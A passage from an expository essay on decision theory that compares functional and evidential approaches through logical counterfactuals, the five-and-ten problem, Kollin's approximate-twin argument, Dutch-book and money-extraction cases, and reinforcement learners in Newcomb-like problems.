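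Soares and Levinstein, who defend FDT, acknowledge these gaps in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017). They write that there is "as yet no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity", where "counterlogicals" means logical counterfactuals, and that such a theory is needed for FDT to succeed, unless FDT can be specified another way. They proceed because they think it is clear what depends on what in the cases they discuss. They assume that, whatever the right theory is, if one instance of a function had a different output, all the others would too. This assumption is enough for the donation game against an exact copy, but not for their own version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the twin runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm.

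### Looking for proofs

An agent could try to work out what follows from F = keep by looking for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a form of UDT that has mathematical descriptions of its environment and its own program. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of its acts implies the outcome, and takes the first act for which it finds one. In the donation game against a copy, it starts with a gain of $10, the result of keeping while the other pays. It finds no proof that either act leads to this, because the copy always does the same as the agent. It then finds a proof that paying leads to a gain of $9, so it pays. With this method, nobody has to draw a graph or identify the agent within its environment.

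However, an agent that searches for proofs about its own choices can choose badly, as the five-and-ten problem shows. An agent that cares only about money can take either $5 or $10. In the informal version given in the LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10*, the agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so it infers that $5 is more than $10, and takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how a simple program can end up in this position. The program can take $5 or $10, and it receives whichever sum it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields a certain amount and taking the $10 yields less. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if the program has enough time, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

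Löb's theorem explains this. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. The statement here is "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If a proof of this exists, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. The agent's formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. The agent then finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such proofs spurious. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent makes the statement true by acting on the proof.

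The same thing can happen to agents that should cooperate. Suppose two copies in the donation game each keep their dollar if they find a proof that keeping yields more than paying, and otherwise pay. The statement is now "if I keep, I gain nothing, and if I pay, I lose $1". A proof of it would lead both copies to keep, which would make both halves true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and with enough time both copies find one and keep their dollars.

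Some changes to the agent help only in simple cases. An agent that considers every proof about the value of its acts, starting with the shortest, takes the $10 in the simple environment. But in an equivalent environment that is harder to predict, the shortest proof is spurious. Making the agent slightly uncertain about which problem it faces often doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%.

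Soares and Fallenstein's agent avoids the trap when it reasons about itself. If it could prove that it would not take some act, it could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a falsehood. It would then take either that act, contradicting the proof, or another act that it had proved leads to the best outcome. But the method can misjudge other programs. If a program always takes the lowest of three prizes, the method may identify the middle prize as the program's best choice, because the program provably never takes it.

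The method is also of little use for agents whose choices match only some of the time. If the other agent makes the same choice as this one 80% of the time, this one cannot prove what either act will lead to. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that their method has trouble with chance. Demski cites a related theory, modal UDT, as evidence that something like FDT can be made precise, at least in toy settings, though modal UDT does badly in Troll Bridge. Garrabrant also proposed an informal conjecture relating proof length to logical counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where the conjecture implies a different answer from the intuitive one. An agent gets 5 for one act, while the other act yields 10 if standard arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not.

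### Conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution

An agent usually doesn't know what its decision function will return until it has finished calculating. Until then, it might assign a probability of 0.5 to each of F = pay and F = keep, even though one of them is mathematically false. Standard probability theory forbids this because it requires certainty about every logical truth. Demski sees significant progress on this problem in logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved.

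With such probabilities, an agent can condition on F instead of applying do. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this in a footnote as "an evidential version of FDT", in which the agent maximises E(V | F = a). They didn't adopt it because they had no formal definition of conditional probability that worked for false logical statements. This version gives the same values as their official formula against an exact copy. It also handles a dependence of 0.01 the same way as one of 0.9, which proof search cannot do.

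Such an agent might still take the $5. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that uses a logical inductor to evaluate its own choices. Nothing guarantees that it will learn to take the $10, because it cannot observe the results of acts it doesn't take. If its initial estimate of the value of taking the $10 is low enough, it will never get the evidence that would correct that estimate. Demski adds that researchers have so far used logical induction to define only a kind of evidential conditional, which behaves more like FDT in some problems but not in general.

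Others would avoid impossible suppositions. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) proposes that the agent erase some of what it knows about itself until more than one choice is consistent with the rest. In the five-and-ten problem, it would forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability and otherwise takes the $10. It could then compare these strategies without contradiction. Leong hasn't worked out a general rule for which information to erase. Schwarz similarly asks why an FDT agent should not just suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem, which could be true.

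Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They concluded that it would not help, because the agent must also imagine that anyone predicting it makes a different prediction, which brings back the original difficulty. In the donation game, an agent that imagines being the kind that keeps must still work out whether its copy keeps too. If it reasons with conditionals, it can get the answer from its credence function. It believes that the two are copies, so when it supposes that it is the kind that keeps, it infers that the other is too. Schwarz's suggestion therefore suits an evidential agent better than one that still needs a graph.

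### A definition of the logical do-operator

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post published by mid-March 2026, tries to define the do operator for graphs that include logical facts. It begins with Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver rescues someone from the desert only if she predicts that they will pay her once they reach town. A passenger already in town has observed something that depends on their own decision procedure. This cannot happen in an ordinary causal graph, where everything that depends on an act comes after it. As a result, two definitions of do that agree in the causal case differ in this one. Under the first, the agent cuts the links leading into its decision and then conditions on the decision. Under the second, it also forgets, before conditioning, whatever it has observed about things that depend on the decision. Unless the agent has committed itself to paying, it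 pays the driver only if it forgets that it is already in town.

The author also considers forgetting without cutting the links. This gives four possible operators:

| | Remember what depends on the decision | Forget what depends on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links into the decision | Doesn't pay the driver | Pays the driver; refuses to pay in logical XOR blackmail |
| Leave the links | Ordinary EDT; doesn't pay the driver | Pays the driver; pays in logical XOR blackmail |

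In logical XOR blackmail, someone finds a proof that they will either burn $10 or die soon, but not both. In the graph, their death does not depend on whether they burn the money. If they leave the links in place, they burn the $10, because doing so is evidence that they will not die soon. If they cut the links, they keep the money. The author doubts that anyone could be in this situation without some real link between the two events.

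The author's "best guess formulation of FDT" both forgets and cuts the links into the agent's decision, but a footnote allows leaving the links in place, and the author is unsure which is better. The choice could matter for acausal cooperation, because the author thinks the version without cutting, which is close to an updateless EDT, is more likely to behave as ECL requires. A plausible reason is that much of the correlation between distant agents comes from facts that influence both their decisions, such as which arguments evolved minds tend to find persuasive. Cutting the links into one agent's decision removes that part of the correlation.

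The modeller first draws the graph from an intuitive guess about which logical facts influence which. The graph implies that some facts are independent given others, and the modeller checks these implications against the agent's probabilities and revises the graph until they match. If the agent already knows the facts, its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1 to show how the facts depend on each other, so it has to go back to a state in which it didn't yet know them. For a logical inductor, this could be an earlier stage of its calculations. An alternative is to treat two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share some structure, which works even for facts the agent already knows. A commenter objected that this would detect only positive dependence, because having a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove.

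The post therefore defines the operator fairly exactly but the graph much more loosely. The author says that a proper formalisation would not need the initial guess, and that different graphs can fit the same probabilities yet imply different results under the do-operator. The agent must also never update on its observations, or it would count the existence of its copies twice. The author says EDT has the same problem and needs the same fix.

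### Whether the other theories escape the problem

MacAskill argues that, without an account of its counterfactuals, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". He tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Either mathematics as a whole and the laws of nature are radically different there, or every statement is true because anything follows from a contradiction. He cannot usefully compare the payoffs of different acts in either case.

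Schwarz argues more specifically that an agent that supposes its function returns "keep" presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. If basic arithmetic implies that the function returns "pay", the agent's beliefs then violate the laws of probability. He therefore doubts that FDT can use the philosopher James Joyce's theorem about expected utility, which Yudkowsky and Soares say applies to it. Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed. If it imagines its function keeping the dollar when paying would send the other agent $10, should it also imagine the function keeping the dollar when paying would send $1,000? If so, the agent might choose an act in one problem because of what a different act would achieve in another.

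Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about conjectures that may be false, and that people can often tell when others are predicting them and take this into account. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions about its own decision function. But mathematicians do not know that an unsettled conjecture is false, so the mathematical example supports conditioning under logical uncertainty more than it supports supposing something one knows to be impossible.

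Demski begins his reply to MacAskill by saying that, as he understands it, FDT was an umbrella term for the decision theories developed at MIRI and was partly vague by design. He thinks UDT shows the main idea more concretely. If one can represent a decision problem as a single-player game, with a tree of possible observations and moves, UDT picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated from the start of the tree. He considers this setting fairly rich, and UDT's recommendation is well defined within it.

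He also points out that CDT needs a graph too, as Yudkowsky had argued earlier. Soares and Fallenstein agree that CDT is underspecified. A sufficiently accurate description of an agent contains transistors or neurons rather than a single item for "the agent's act", and if the agent runs on several machines, it can be hard to say where it ends. Demski doubts that physical causes are always easier to learn about than logical ones. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls both players than that they run on separate computers. These are good answers to a defender of CDT such as Schwarz, but they do not apply to the evidential calculation, which uses no graph.

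Demski agrees that the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals would seem damning if some other approach could manage without one, but he doesn't believe any can. He argues that EDT has to deal with agents that can deduce which action they will take, and so cannot condition on taking any other. Demski and Garrabrant trace this problem to the standard assumption that a Bayesian agent is certain of every logical truth, including what its own source code will do. A theory of evidential reasoning for deterministic agents therefore needs an account of logical uncertainty, just as FDT does. Demski also argued that CDT's physical counterfactuals must ultimately be mathematical ones because physics is mathematics, but he later withdrew that argument.

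This reply is strongest for an ideal agent with complete knowledge of itself. People deciding whether to cooperate with distant strangers can usually apply EDT with the probabilities they have. To apply the official version of FDT, they also need a graph, and nobody knows how to draw one for distant strangers. Demski observes that a Bayesian's probabilities aren't objectively determined either, and that logical counterfactuals might be subjective in the same way. But he accepts that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

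### How much a version with conditionals would settle

FDT may not require the graph, since Soares meant its formal definition to leave room for conditionals. According to one participant in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, the name originally referred to all theories resembling UDT, but some people later began to use it only for those closest to CDT. The paper itself notes that some functional decision theorists don't fully endorse its equations.

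If the agent may maximise E(V | F = a), it no longer needs the graph, the do operator or a rule for what follows from a falsehood. In the donation game, it can use its probabilities for the other agent's choice conditional on its own function's output. This is essentially Kollin's proposal. A researcher who prefers conditionals for work on ECL could adopt it and still call it FDT. Like EDT, the agent would have difficulty with outputs it is certain not to produce.

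Allowing this version would weaken one of Yudkowsky and Soares's own arguments against EDT. They imagine someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Conditional on her taking the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 with everything else as it actually is, she would have been poorer. They conclude that agents should use counterfactuals rather than conditionals. The same reasoning applies to an agent that conditions on its function's output, because if the function returned "take the $1", there was probably a good reason too. A defender of the conditional version could reply that the agent also conditions on everything it knows, including that there is no such stranger, but a defender of EDT can say the same.

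The two versions would also still give different recommendations in some cases. In logical XOR blackmail, an agent that conditions on its function's output burns the $10, while one that cuts the links keeps it. If FDT covers both versions, it gives no single recommendation in this case.

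## Applying both accounts to agents that are similar but not identical

The conditional and counterfactual versions of FDT also give different recommendations when the other agent is similar but not a copy. Kollin's *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (September 2022) argues for conditionals on this basis. He challenges an assumption that proponents of FDT sometimes make in passing. Soares and Levinstein's FDT agent expects its twin to match it even if the twin runs only a close approximation of its algorithm, and Kollin can find no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough. Soares and Levinstein write that if a predictor runs an imperfect approximation of an agent, the two outputs "should still counterfactually covary", but they leave this to the theory of functional similarity that is still missing.

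### Two approximations of one ideal

Kollin notes that real agents do not follow any decision theory perfectly. An agent with limited computing power might estimate expected utilities from a random sample of outcomes, or use rules of thumb when it can't solve a planning problem exactly. Two such agents will probably take different shortcuts. Kollin thinks of a decision theory as a possibly infinite table that lists an act for every situation. In his graphs, a node for a decision theory represents its whole table. If two agents' tables differ anywhere, the agents are computing different functions, and the graph needs a node for each.

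He also assumes that arrows run from the ideal theory to both approximations. He says he has no great argument for this, but finds it natural to treat an approximation as the ideal with some noise added. He assumes too that the agents' errors are independent, so once you know what the ideal recommends, one agent's choice gives you no further evidence about the other's.

If one agent applies the do operator to its own output, the operator cuts the arrow from the ideal to that output. Supposing that the agent pays then changes nothing about the ideal or the other agent, so it keeps its dollar. If the agent instead conditions on its output, reasoning that ends in paying is evidence that the ideal recommends paying, and so that the other agent pays too.

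Kollin compares this with a follower of CDT who regards a perfect physical copy as literally the same agent. This person could cooperate with the copy, since their two choices would be a single choice. But painting their rooms slightly different colours would make them different agents and end the cooperation. He thinks the counterfactual form of FDT has the same weakness, but that it is milder because an algorithm stays the same whatever it runs on.

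### The example in numbers

Suppose that, as far as the agents know, the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend paying or keeping in the donation game. Each agent independently follows that recommendation with probability 0.8. If this agent pays, the ideal theory recommends paying with probability 0.8, so the other agent pays with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If this agent keeps, the other pays with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The evidential dependence d is therefore 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, well above the 0.1 needed for paying to have the higher expected payoff. The expected payoff is $5.80 for paying and $3.20 for keeping, a difference of $2.60.

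If the agent sets only its own output, the other agent's probability of paying stays at 0.5. The expected value is then $4 for paying and $5 for keeping the money, so the agent keeps it.

An agent could also suppose a change in what the ideal recommends and follow that recommendation itself. The other agent's probability of paying would then be 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the recommendation. With this difference of 0.6, paying would gain $5. The table shows the gain from paying under each method as the approximations improve.

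| Probability that each agent matches the ideal | Conditioning on one's own choice | Setting one's own output | Setting the ideal's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −$0.60 | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| 0.8 | +$2.60 | −$1.00 | +$5.00 |
| 0.99 | +$8.60 | −$1.00 | +$8.80 |
| Both run the ideal itself | +$9.00 | +$9.00 | +$9.00 |

If the agent conditions on its choice, its gain rises smoothly as the two agents become more similar. If it instead sets the output of its own function, it loses $1 unless the two functions are identical, in which case it gains $9. Kollin calls logical causation brittle because of this jump.

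An FDT agent could reply that the two agents might be using the same approximation. Kollin accepts that this works in principle. If the agent has a 1% credence that both run the same function, and sees no other link between them, setting its output to "pay" raises the other's probability of paying by 0.01. That is worth $0.10 in expectation, so paying still loses $0.90. The agent should pay only if its credence exceeds 10%. Kollin thinks its credence won't be that high, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the link.

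However, the 10% comes from the payoffs. In the public-good case with a billion agents, an FDT agent breaks even if one in a million of the others run its exact function. A very large universe might contain that many. But ECL needs partners with different values, and Soares and Levinstein describe an agent as a decision algorithm combined with credences and utilities. If the shared function has to include the utilities, agents who share it have nothing to trade. So this reply helps with ECL only if agents who want different things can still count as running the same function.

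### Choosing which node to set

Another possible reply, based on the table, is to have the agent set the ideal's recommendation rather than its own output. Soares and Levinstein's slogan for FDT is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action", but Kollin's example has three algorithms to choose from: the agent's own, the other agent's and the ideal that both approximate. The agent should keep if it sets its own algorithm's output and pay if it sets the ideal's.

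Yudkowsky and Soares's formula sets the agent's output for what it has observed. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* shows that this causes trouble even for exact copies. In its example, someone clones a deterministic agent and has the clones play a Prisoner's Dilemma, with one randomly made the guard and the other the inmate. The guard gets 4 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, 6 for defecting alone and −4 for cooperating alone. The inmate gets 1 less in each case. Each clone learns its role before choosing. The function's outputs for "you are the guard" and "you are the inmate" are separate variables, and neither depends on the other. Even if both depend on some earlier computation, the do operator cuts the arrow from that computation to the output being set. Each clone therefore treats the other's choice as fixed and defects.

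In the comments, a reader pointed to a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies. An agent using this version sets a node upstream of both outputs, so it can choose "cooperate in either role". The post's author agreed that this solves the problem. Kollin suggests the same remedy for asymmetric games between ideal agents.

The remedy works because a single function produces both clones' policies. Two approximators have separate policy-producing functions, and the only node upstream of both is the ideal. Setting that node goes further than the footnote does, because the agent would be supposing a change in something that its own reasoning does not determine. The risk, as the first row of the table shows, is that an agent that matches the ideal only 60% of the time would pay as if it controlled what the ideal recommends. An evidential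 agent would keep, because its choice is such weak evidence about the other agent (d = 0.04).

### Imagining oneself as the ideal reasoner

Kollin considers a way, which he credits to Finnveden, for an agent to indirectly set the ideal reasoner's recommendation. Each agent tries to do what the ideal reasoner would do and knows that the other's choice depends on the ideal. So each could imagine being the ideal reasoner and act as if it partly influenced the other, in proportion to the other's accuracy. It seems both would then pay.

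Kollin doubts this because he isn't sure that an agent who reasons this way has any influence. If it has none, the agents are only pretending to have it and might as well choose to keep. Even if the influence is real, when only one agent imagines being the ideal reasoner, the other sees that its own choice doesn't affect the ideal reasoner's choice, and so it keeps.

If both agents imagine an ideal reasoner, each pictures it playing against an approximator. This ideal reasoner knows that its opponent also imagines itself to be ideal, believes that both players are ideal, and will therefore pay. Because the opponent is copying what an ideal reasoner would do against another ideal reasoner, the ideal reasoner can refuse to pay without losing the opponent's payment. It expects $10 if it refuses and $9 if it pays. Both agents follow this reasoning and refuse, each expecting the other to pay,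 so both end up with nothing.

An agent could avoid this by choosing a policy before considering whether it is the ideal reasoner or the approximator. Kollin thinks the agent might then have to give up some of its computing power or ignore its best estimates. This approach also works only if the other agent does the same. His argument is informal, and he says that a proper formalisation might settle whether the influence is real. Until someone provides one, a functional agent has no agreed way to use what it knows about the shared ideal, whereas an evidential agent uses it automatically by conditioning.

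### Whether similar agents share a smaller function

Soares argues that agents need to share much less than Kollin supposes. In *Notes on can you control the past*, his comments to Carlsmith, he distinguishes a person from that person's decision algorithm, which is much smaller. Suppose he and Carlsmith face a game that, after some arithmetic, turns out to be a stag hunt. Players in a stag hunt do best by hunting the stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, and hunting hare guarantees a smaller reward. Soares thinks both would recognise the game, do the same utility calculation with a bit of reasoning about the other player, and reach the same answer. That calculation determines both their choices, although neither controls the other. If they instead had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, their pictures would not match,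 because the drawings would depend on everything else about them.

Two agents can share a calculation even if it looks different in each. A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* imagines twins in a red room and a blue room, whose programs are in languages that differ only in swapping upper-case and lower-case letters. One twin assumes that its own program cooperates and considers the steps that led to this. Swapping the colours and letter cases throughout turns these into the steps by which the other twin cooperates, so the different room colours don't stop the twins from sharing a calculation. This doesn't help with agents that use different samples or rules of thumb, because no such translation turns one agent's steps into the other's.

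Kollin discusses a similar idea, which Oesterheld suggested to him. Two agents might follow the ideal exactly in easy situations, such as a textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, and only approximate it in harder ones. Kollin finds this fairly realistic, but he says the agents would have to draw the line between easy and hard situations in exactly the same place, because otherwise their tables for the easy situations would be different functions. An agent with more computing power could follow the ideal in more situations, so the two lines would probably differ. He adds that most situations that matter are too messy for anyone to follow the ideal with near certainty.

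A commenter on Kollin's post objected that he was taking the rules for logical nodes too seriously. People add such nodes to a causal model to get a practical picture of what happens when they decide something. Agents with different concerns may need different pictures, and the history of an agent's software doesn't determine which one is right. On this view, if two agents would do the same calculation in the donation game, a modeller can draw one node for that calculation and ignore the rest of their tables.

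This seems right for the donation game. Kollin's demand that two tables agree everywhere is stricter than the model's purpose requires. But once the modeller may decide which differences to ignore, she needs to know how much similarity is enough. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski said that nearly everyone who has thought hard about this agrees that one controls "the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble you". But he measured resemblance by correlation, as evidential theory does. A functional agent that draws its graph on this basis has to estimate the conditional probabilities first, and in the donation game it could then decide without drawing the graph. In 2026, a commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* still described algorithmic similarity as an unsolved problem for FDT. The commenter wrote that without a solution, one has only "Self-FDT",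 which reliably cooperates only with copies that are exact down to the source code.

Decisions about ECL also resemble the drawing much more than a stag hunt. A person has to judge which values are common elsewhere in the universe, how to promote them and whether the whole argument is sound. Soares acknowledges that people still undecided between decision theories tend to have "complicated, messy, heuristical decision-procedures" that depend on their personalities and on whatever arguments they have just heard. He says that such a person's decision algorithm is almost the whole person. Most people thinking about ECL are probably in this position, so his small shared function is least plausible in the cases that are most important to ECL.

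### Splitting an imperfect match into cases

Soares also answers the complaint that predictors are never perfect in real life. He says any decision problem can be split into a case where the predictor is accurate and a case where it isn't. For example, a predictor that reasons correctly 95% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin is right 97.5% of the time. He says CDT, EDT and FDT all agree on how to combine the two cases, and concludes that people who disagree with FDT must disagree about the accurate case. Soares says he has sketched a proof of the general result but hasn't had a computer check it.

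The same method seems to fit the donation example. Suppose the other agent copied this agent's choice with probability 0.36 and otherwise tossed a coin. It would then pay with probability 0.68 if this agent pays and 0.32 if this agent keeps its money, as before. An FDT agent that accepted this description would calculate the same gain of $2.60 as an evidential agent, and would pay.

But neither agent in Kollin's example copies the other. The other agent follows the ideal as well as it can, and on the functional account it would have done the same whatever this agent's output had been. Carlsmith asked Soares whether what matters is that a prediction is sensitive to the agent's choice, rather than that it happens to be right, and Soares said he preferred to think about it that way. Carlsmith also doubted that a predictor that is accurate some percentage of the time is always equivalent to one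 that is infallible in some cases and not in others. Soares agreed that the two aren't always equivalent, though he thinks they are in most simple problems where only the prediction's accuracy matters.

The split therefore helps when a predictor models the agent, and Kollin largely agrees on this point. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem approximates the agent's own approximation, her forecast is downstream of the agent's function, and the agent can take this into account. Similarly, if one agent builds its approximation from the other's outputs, there may be an arrow between them, and both may cooperate. There is no such arrow between two strangers who resemble each other only because they approximate the same ideal.

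### Settling on the same approximation

Perhaps some ways of approximating a theory are Schelling points, options that stand out enough that similar agents would choose them without communicating. Kollin finds this plausible, but thinks it helps the evidential agent at least as much as the functional one.

In the running example, suppose there is a 5% chance that both agents use an identical approximation, and that otherwise each matches the ideal independently with probability 0.8. The evidential dependence rises from 0.36 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.392, which raises the evidential agent's expected gain from paying to $2.92. The agent that sets its own output counts only the 5%, so it still expects to lose $0.50 by paying. If the chance of an identical approximation is 15%, both kinds of agent pay, with expected gains of $3.56 and $0.50 respectively.

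Kollin doubts that a Schelling point could ever be precise enough for the functional agent. The idea also assumes that the two agents have similar resources. An agent with ten times the other's computing power would have to reason less accurately than it could to match the other. It might agree to this if it chose its policy before learning which of them was more powerful. But then it would need to believe that it could really have been the weaker one, and Kollin isn't sure that agents would want to be updateless about this.

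### When the evidential link is too weak

Evidential agents also stop cooperating if the correlation is low enough. In the running example, d exceeds 0.1 only if each agent matches the ideal more than about 66% of the time. If their accuracies differ, d is (2r − 1) × (2s − 1), where r and s are their probabilities of matching. An agent that matches the ideal 90% of the time should keep its dollar against one that matches it 55% of the time, because d is only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Kollin adds that agents which approximate the evidential theory badly may overlook the correlation. Working out correlations takes a lot of computation, so an agent with little computing power might consider only causal effects and behave like a follower of CDT.

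He also doubts that real agents start from an ideal and simplify it. They might begin with a few basic principles and refine them as they become more capable. Two AI developers could give their systems slightly different principles, and the systems might then develop in different directions before they meet. The correlation between them could be much lower than in the example, so even two evidential agents might fail to cooperate. Kollin replies that the objection doesn't favour the counterfactual version, since agents with different starting principles are even less likely to compute the same function. But the objection matters for ECL, because distant civilisations presumably developed their ways of reasoning separately and from the bottom up.

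The agents also have to be unsure what the ideal recommends. Kollin's condition is that nothing "screens off" one choice from the other, meaning that the agent doesn't already know something that makes its own choice uninformative about the other's. As with copies that sometimes slip, d shrinks as an agent becomes more confident of the answer, and it would be zero if the agent were certain. If each agent still matches the ideal with probability 0.8 but is 95% confident that the ideal recommends paying, d falls to about 0.097, and paying loses about three cents. Exact copies can avoid a similar problem by conditioning on what their shared reasoning recommends, but these agents make their errors in the reasoning itself. An agent that has worked through the example has some reason to be confident that an ideal evidential reasoner would pay, so its evidence about the other agent may weaken as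 it understands the problem better.

Kollin claims only that people who want an updateless theory to cooperate robustly with similar opponents should, other things being equal, prefer the version with conditionals. He thinks no neutral measure of success makes one decision theory better than another, and he assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with an opponent who is similar but not identical. Someone who thinks that only exact copies have reason to pay can accept every step of his argument and still keep the dollar.

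## Getting the probabilities by learning

In the examples so far, the agents already had the conditional probabilities they needed. Supporters of evidential decision theory can argue that an agent that learns from experience will get these probabilities without any special method. It records what followed each of its acts and uses the record to estimate the probability of each outcome given an act. No agent can keep a similar record for logical counterfactuals, because nobody observes what would have followed if a function had produced a different output.

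Suppose an agent plays the donation game 1,000 times and sees the result of each round. It pays in 500 rounds, and the other agent pays in 400 of those. It keeps its dollar in the remaining 500, and the other agent pays in 100 of those. The agent has gained an average of $7 a round by paying and $2 by keeping its dollar. It can compare these averages without knowing why the two agents' choices tend to match.

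Whether the averages are a good guide to the next round depends on how the agent made its past choices. Suppose the agents' choices match because they reason alike. If this agent had tossed a coin each round to explore its options, its record would show no dependence between its choices and the others', because the coin tosses bypassed the reasoning they share. The averages would then be a poor guide to a round in which it chooses by reasoning.

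### Betting against an agent's counterfactuals

An agent with a good record might also accept that the other agent usually pays when it does, yet treat the other's choice as fixed when deciding. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski argues that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. He uses "CDT" for every approach that relies on counterfactuals, so his argument also applies to FDT.

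His example is Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will choose and is waiting there. A follower of CDT chooses each city with probability 0.5 and, while choosing, thinks it has an even chance of survival. The bookmaker offers a side bet with a stake of 1 unit of utility that returns 3 if the agent survives. The agent expects to gain 0.5 from the bet, so it accepts. Just after the agent has chosen, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to hand over 3 if it survives. The agent now expects to die, so it accepts again. The two transfers of 3 cancel out, and the agent loses 0.5 whether or not it survives.

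The same trick works on Kollin's two agents, which each match an ideal theory 80% of the time. Before choosing, each agent gives itself a 0.5 probability of paying in the donation game. Given that one pays, the other pays with probability 0.68, but an agent that sets only its own output keeps this probability at 0.5. Before the agent decides, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for 10 cents. If the agent pays, the ticket wins $1 if the other agent also pays and loses $1 if the other keeps. If the agent keeps, the ticket is void. At this stage, the agent treats its own choice like any other uncertain event, so it values the ticket at 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.32) = $0.18 and buys it.

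While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers it 5 cents to take the opposite side of the same bet. The agent now reasons with counterfactuals: if it pays, it has an even chance of winning or losing the dollar, and if it keeps, the bet is void. Taking the opposite side seems to cost it nothing, so it accepts the 5 cents. The two bets cancel out, and the agent has lost 5 cents overall. Foreseeing the second offer would not have helped, as long as the bookmaker makes it whether or not the agent bought the ticket. An agent that reasons with conditionals decides to pay and values its ticket at 36 cents, so it refuses the second offer.

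The argument does not cover acts of probability zero, and the possible loss is small for unlikely acts. If the agent thought it had only a 1% chance of paying, the ticket would be worth about a third of a cent. Demski accepts that a gap between counterfactual and conditional expectations is easier to defend when the act is less likely. An agent that knows it sets only its own output will be fairly sure it will keep its dollar, so the bookmaker can't take much from it.

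In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski keeps counterfactuals but proposes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones in real situations. He also says the agent should not calculate its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones, because he thinks an agent that does so fails at Troll Bridge. A functional agent could meet this requirement by revising its graph until its paying raised the other's probability of paying to 0.68, and it would then pay. The Dutch book therefore supports the probabilities the evidential account uses more than its method of calculating them.

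*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a related way to take money from followers of CDT. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Any box he buys therefore contains $0.75 on average, which is $0.25 less than he pays. But she has filled at least one box, so he must think that one of them is at least 50% likely to be full. CDT requires him to hold her prediction fixed, so that box seems to be worth at least $1.50, and he buys it.

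The loss becomes certain if the seller also offers, on Monday, to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a seller who predicts only slightly better than chance can still profit by adjusting the prize. They assume a risk-neutral buyer. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that in similar cases a risk-averse follower of CDT can take the safe option.

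EDT and FDT both recommend buying nothing, so this case doesn't help us choose between them. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, also warns that for almost any two theories, someone can find cases where one does better on average than the other. He describes a series of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT.

### Learners that put a value on each act

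*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, end up doing. These learners estimate the value of each act from the rewards that followed it, and they increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In the paper's environments, the reward can depend on both the act the agent takes and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act.

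In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its random choice will turn out. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and taking both boxes adds 5. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability x, that box is full with probability x. Taking one box then yields 10x on average, and taking both yields 10x + 5. The agent learns that taking both is better by 5 whatever x is, so it gradually moves towards always taking both. It ends up with 5 a round, when it could have had 10 by always taking one.

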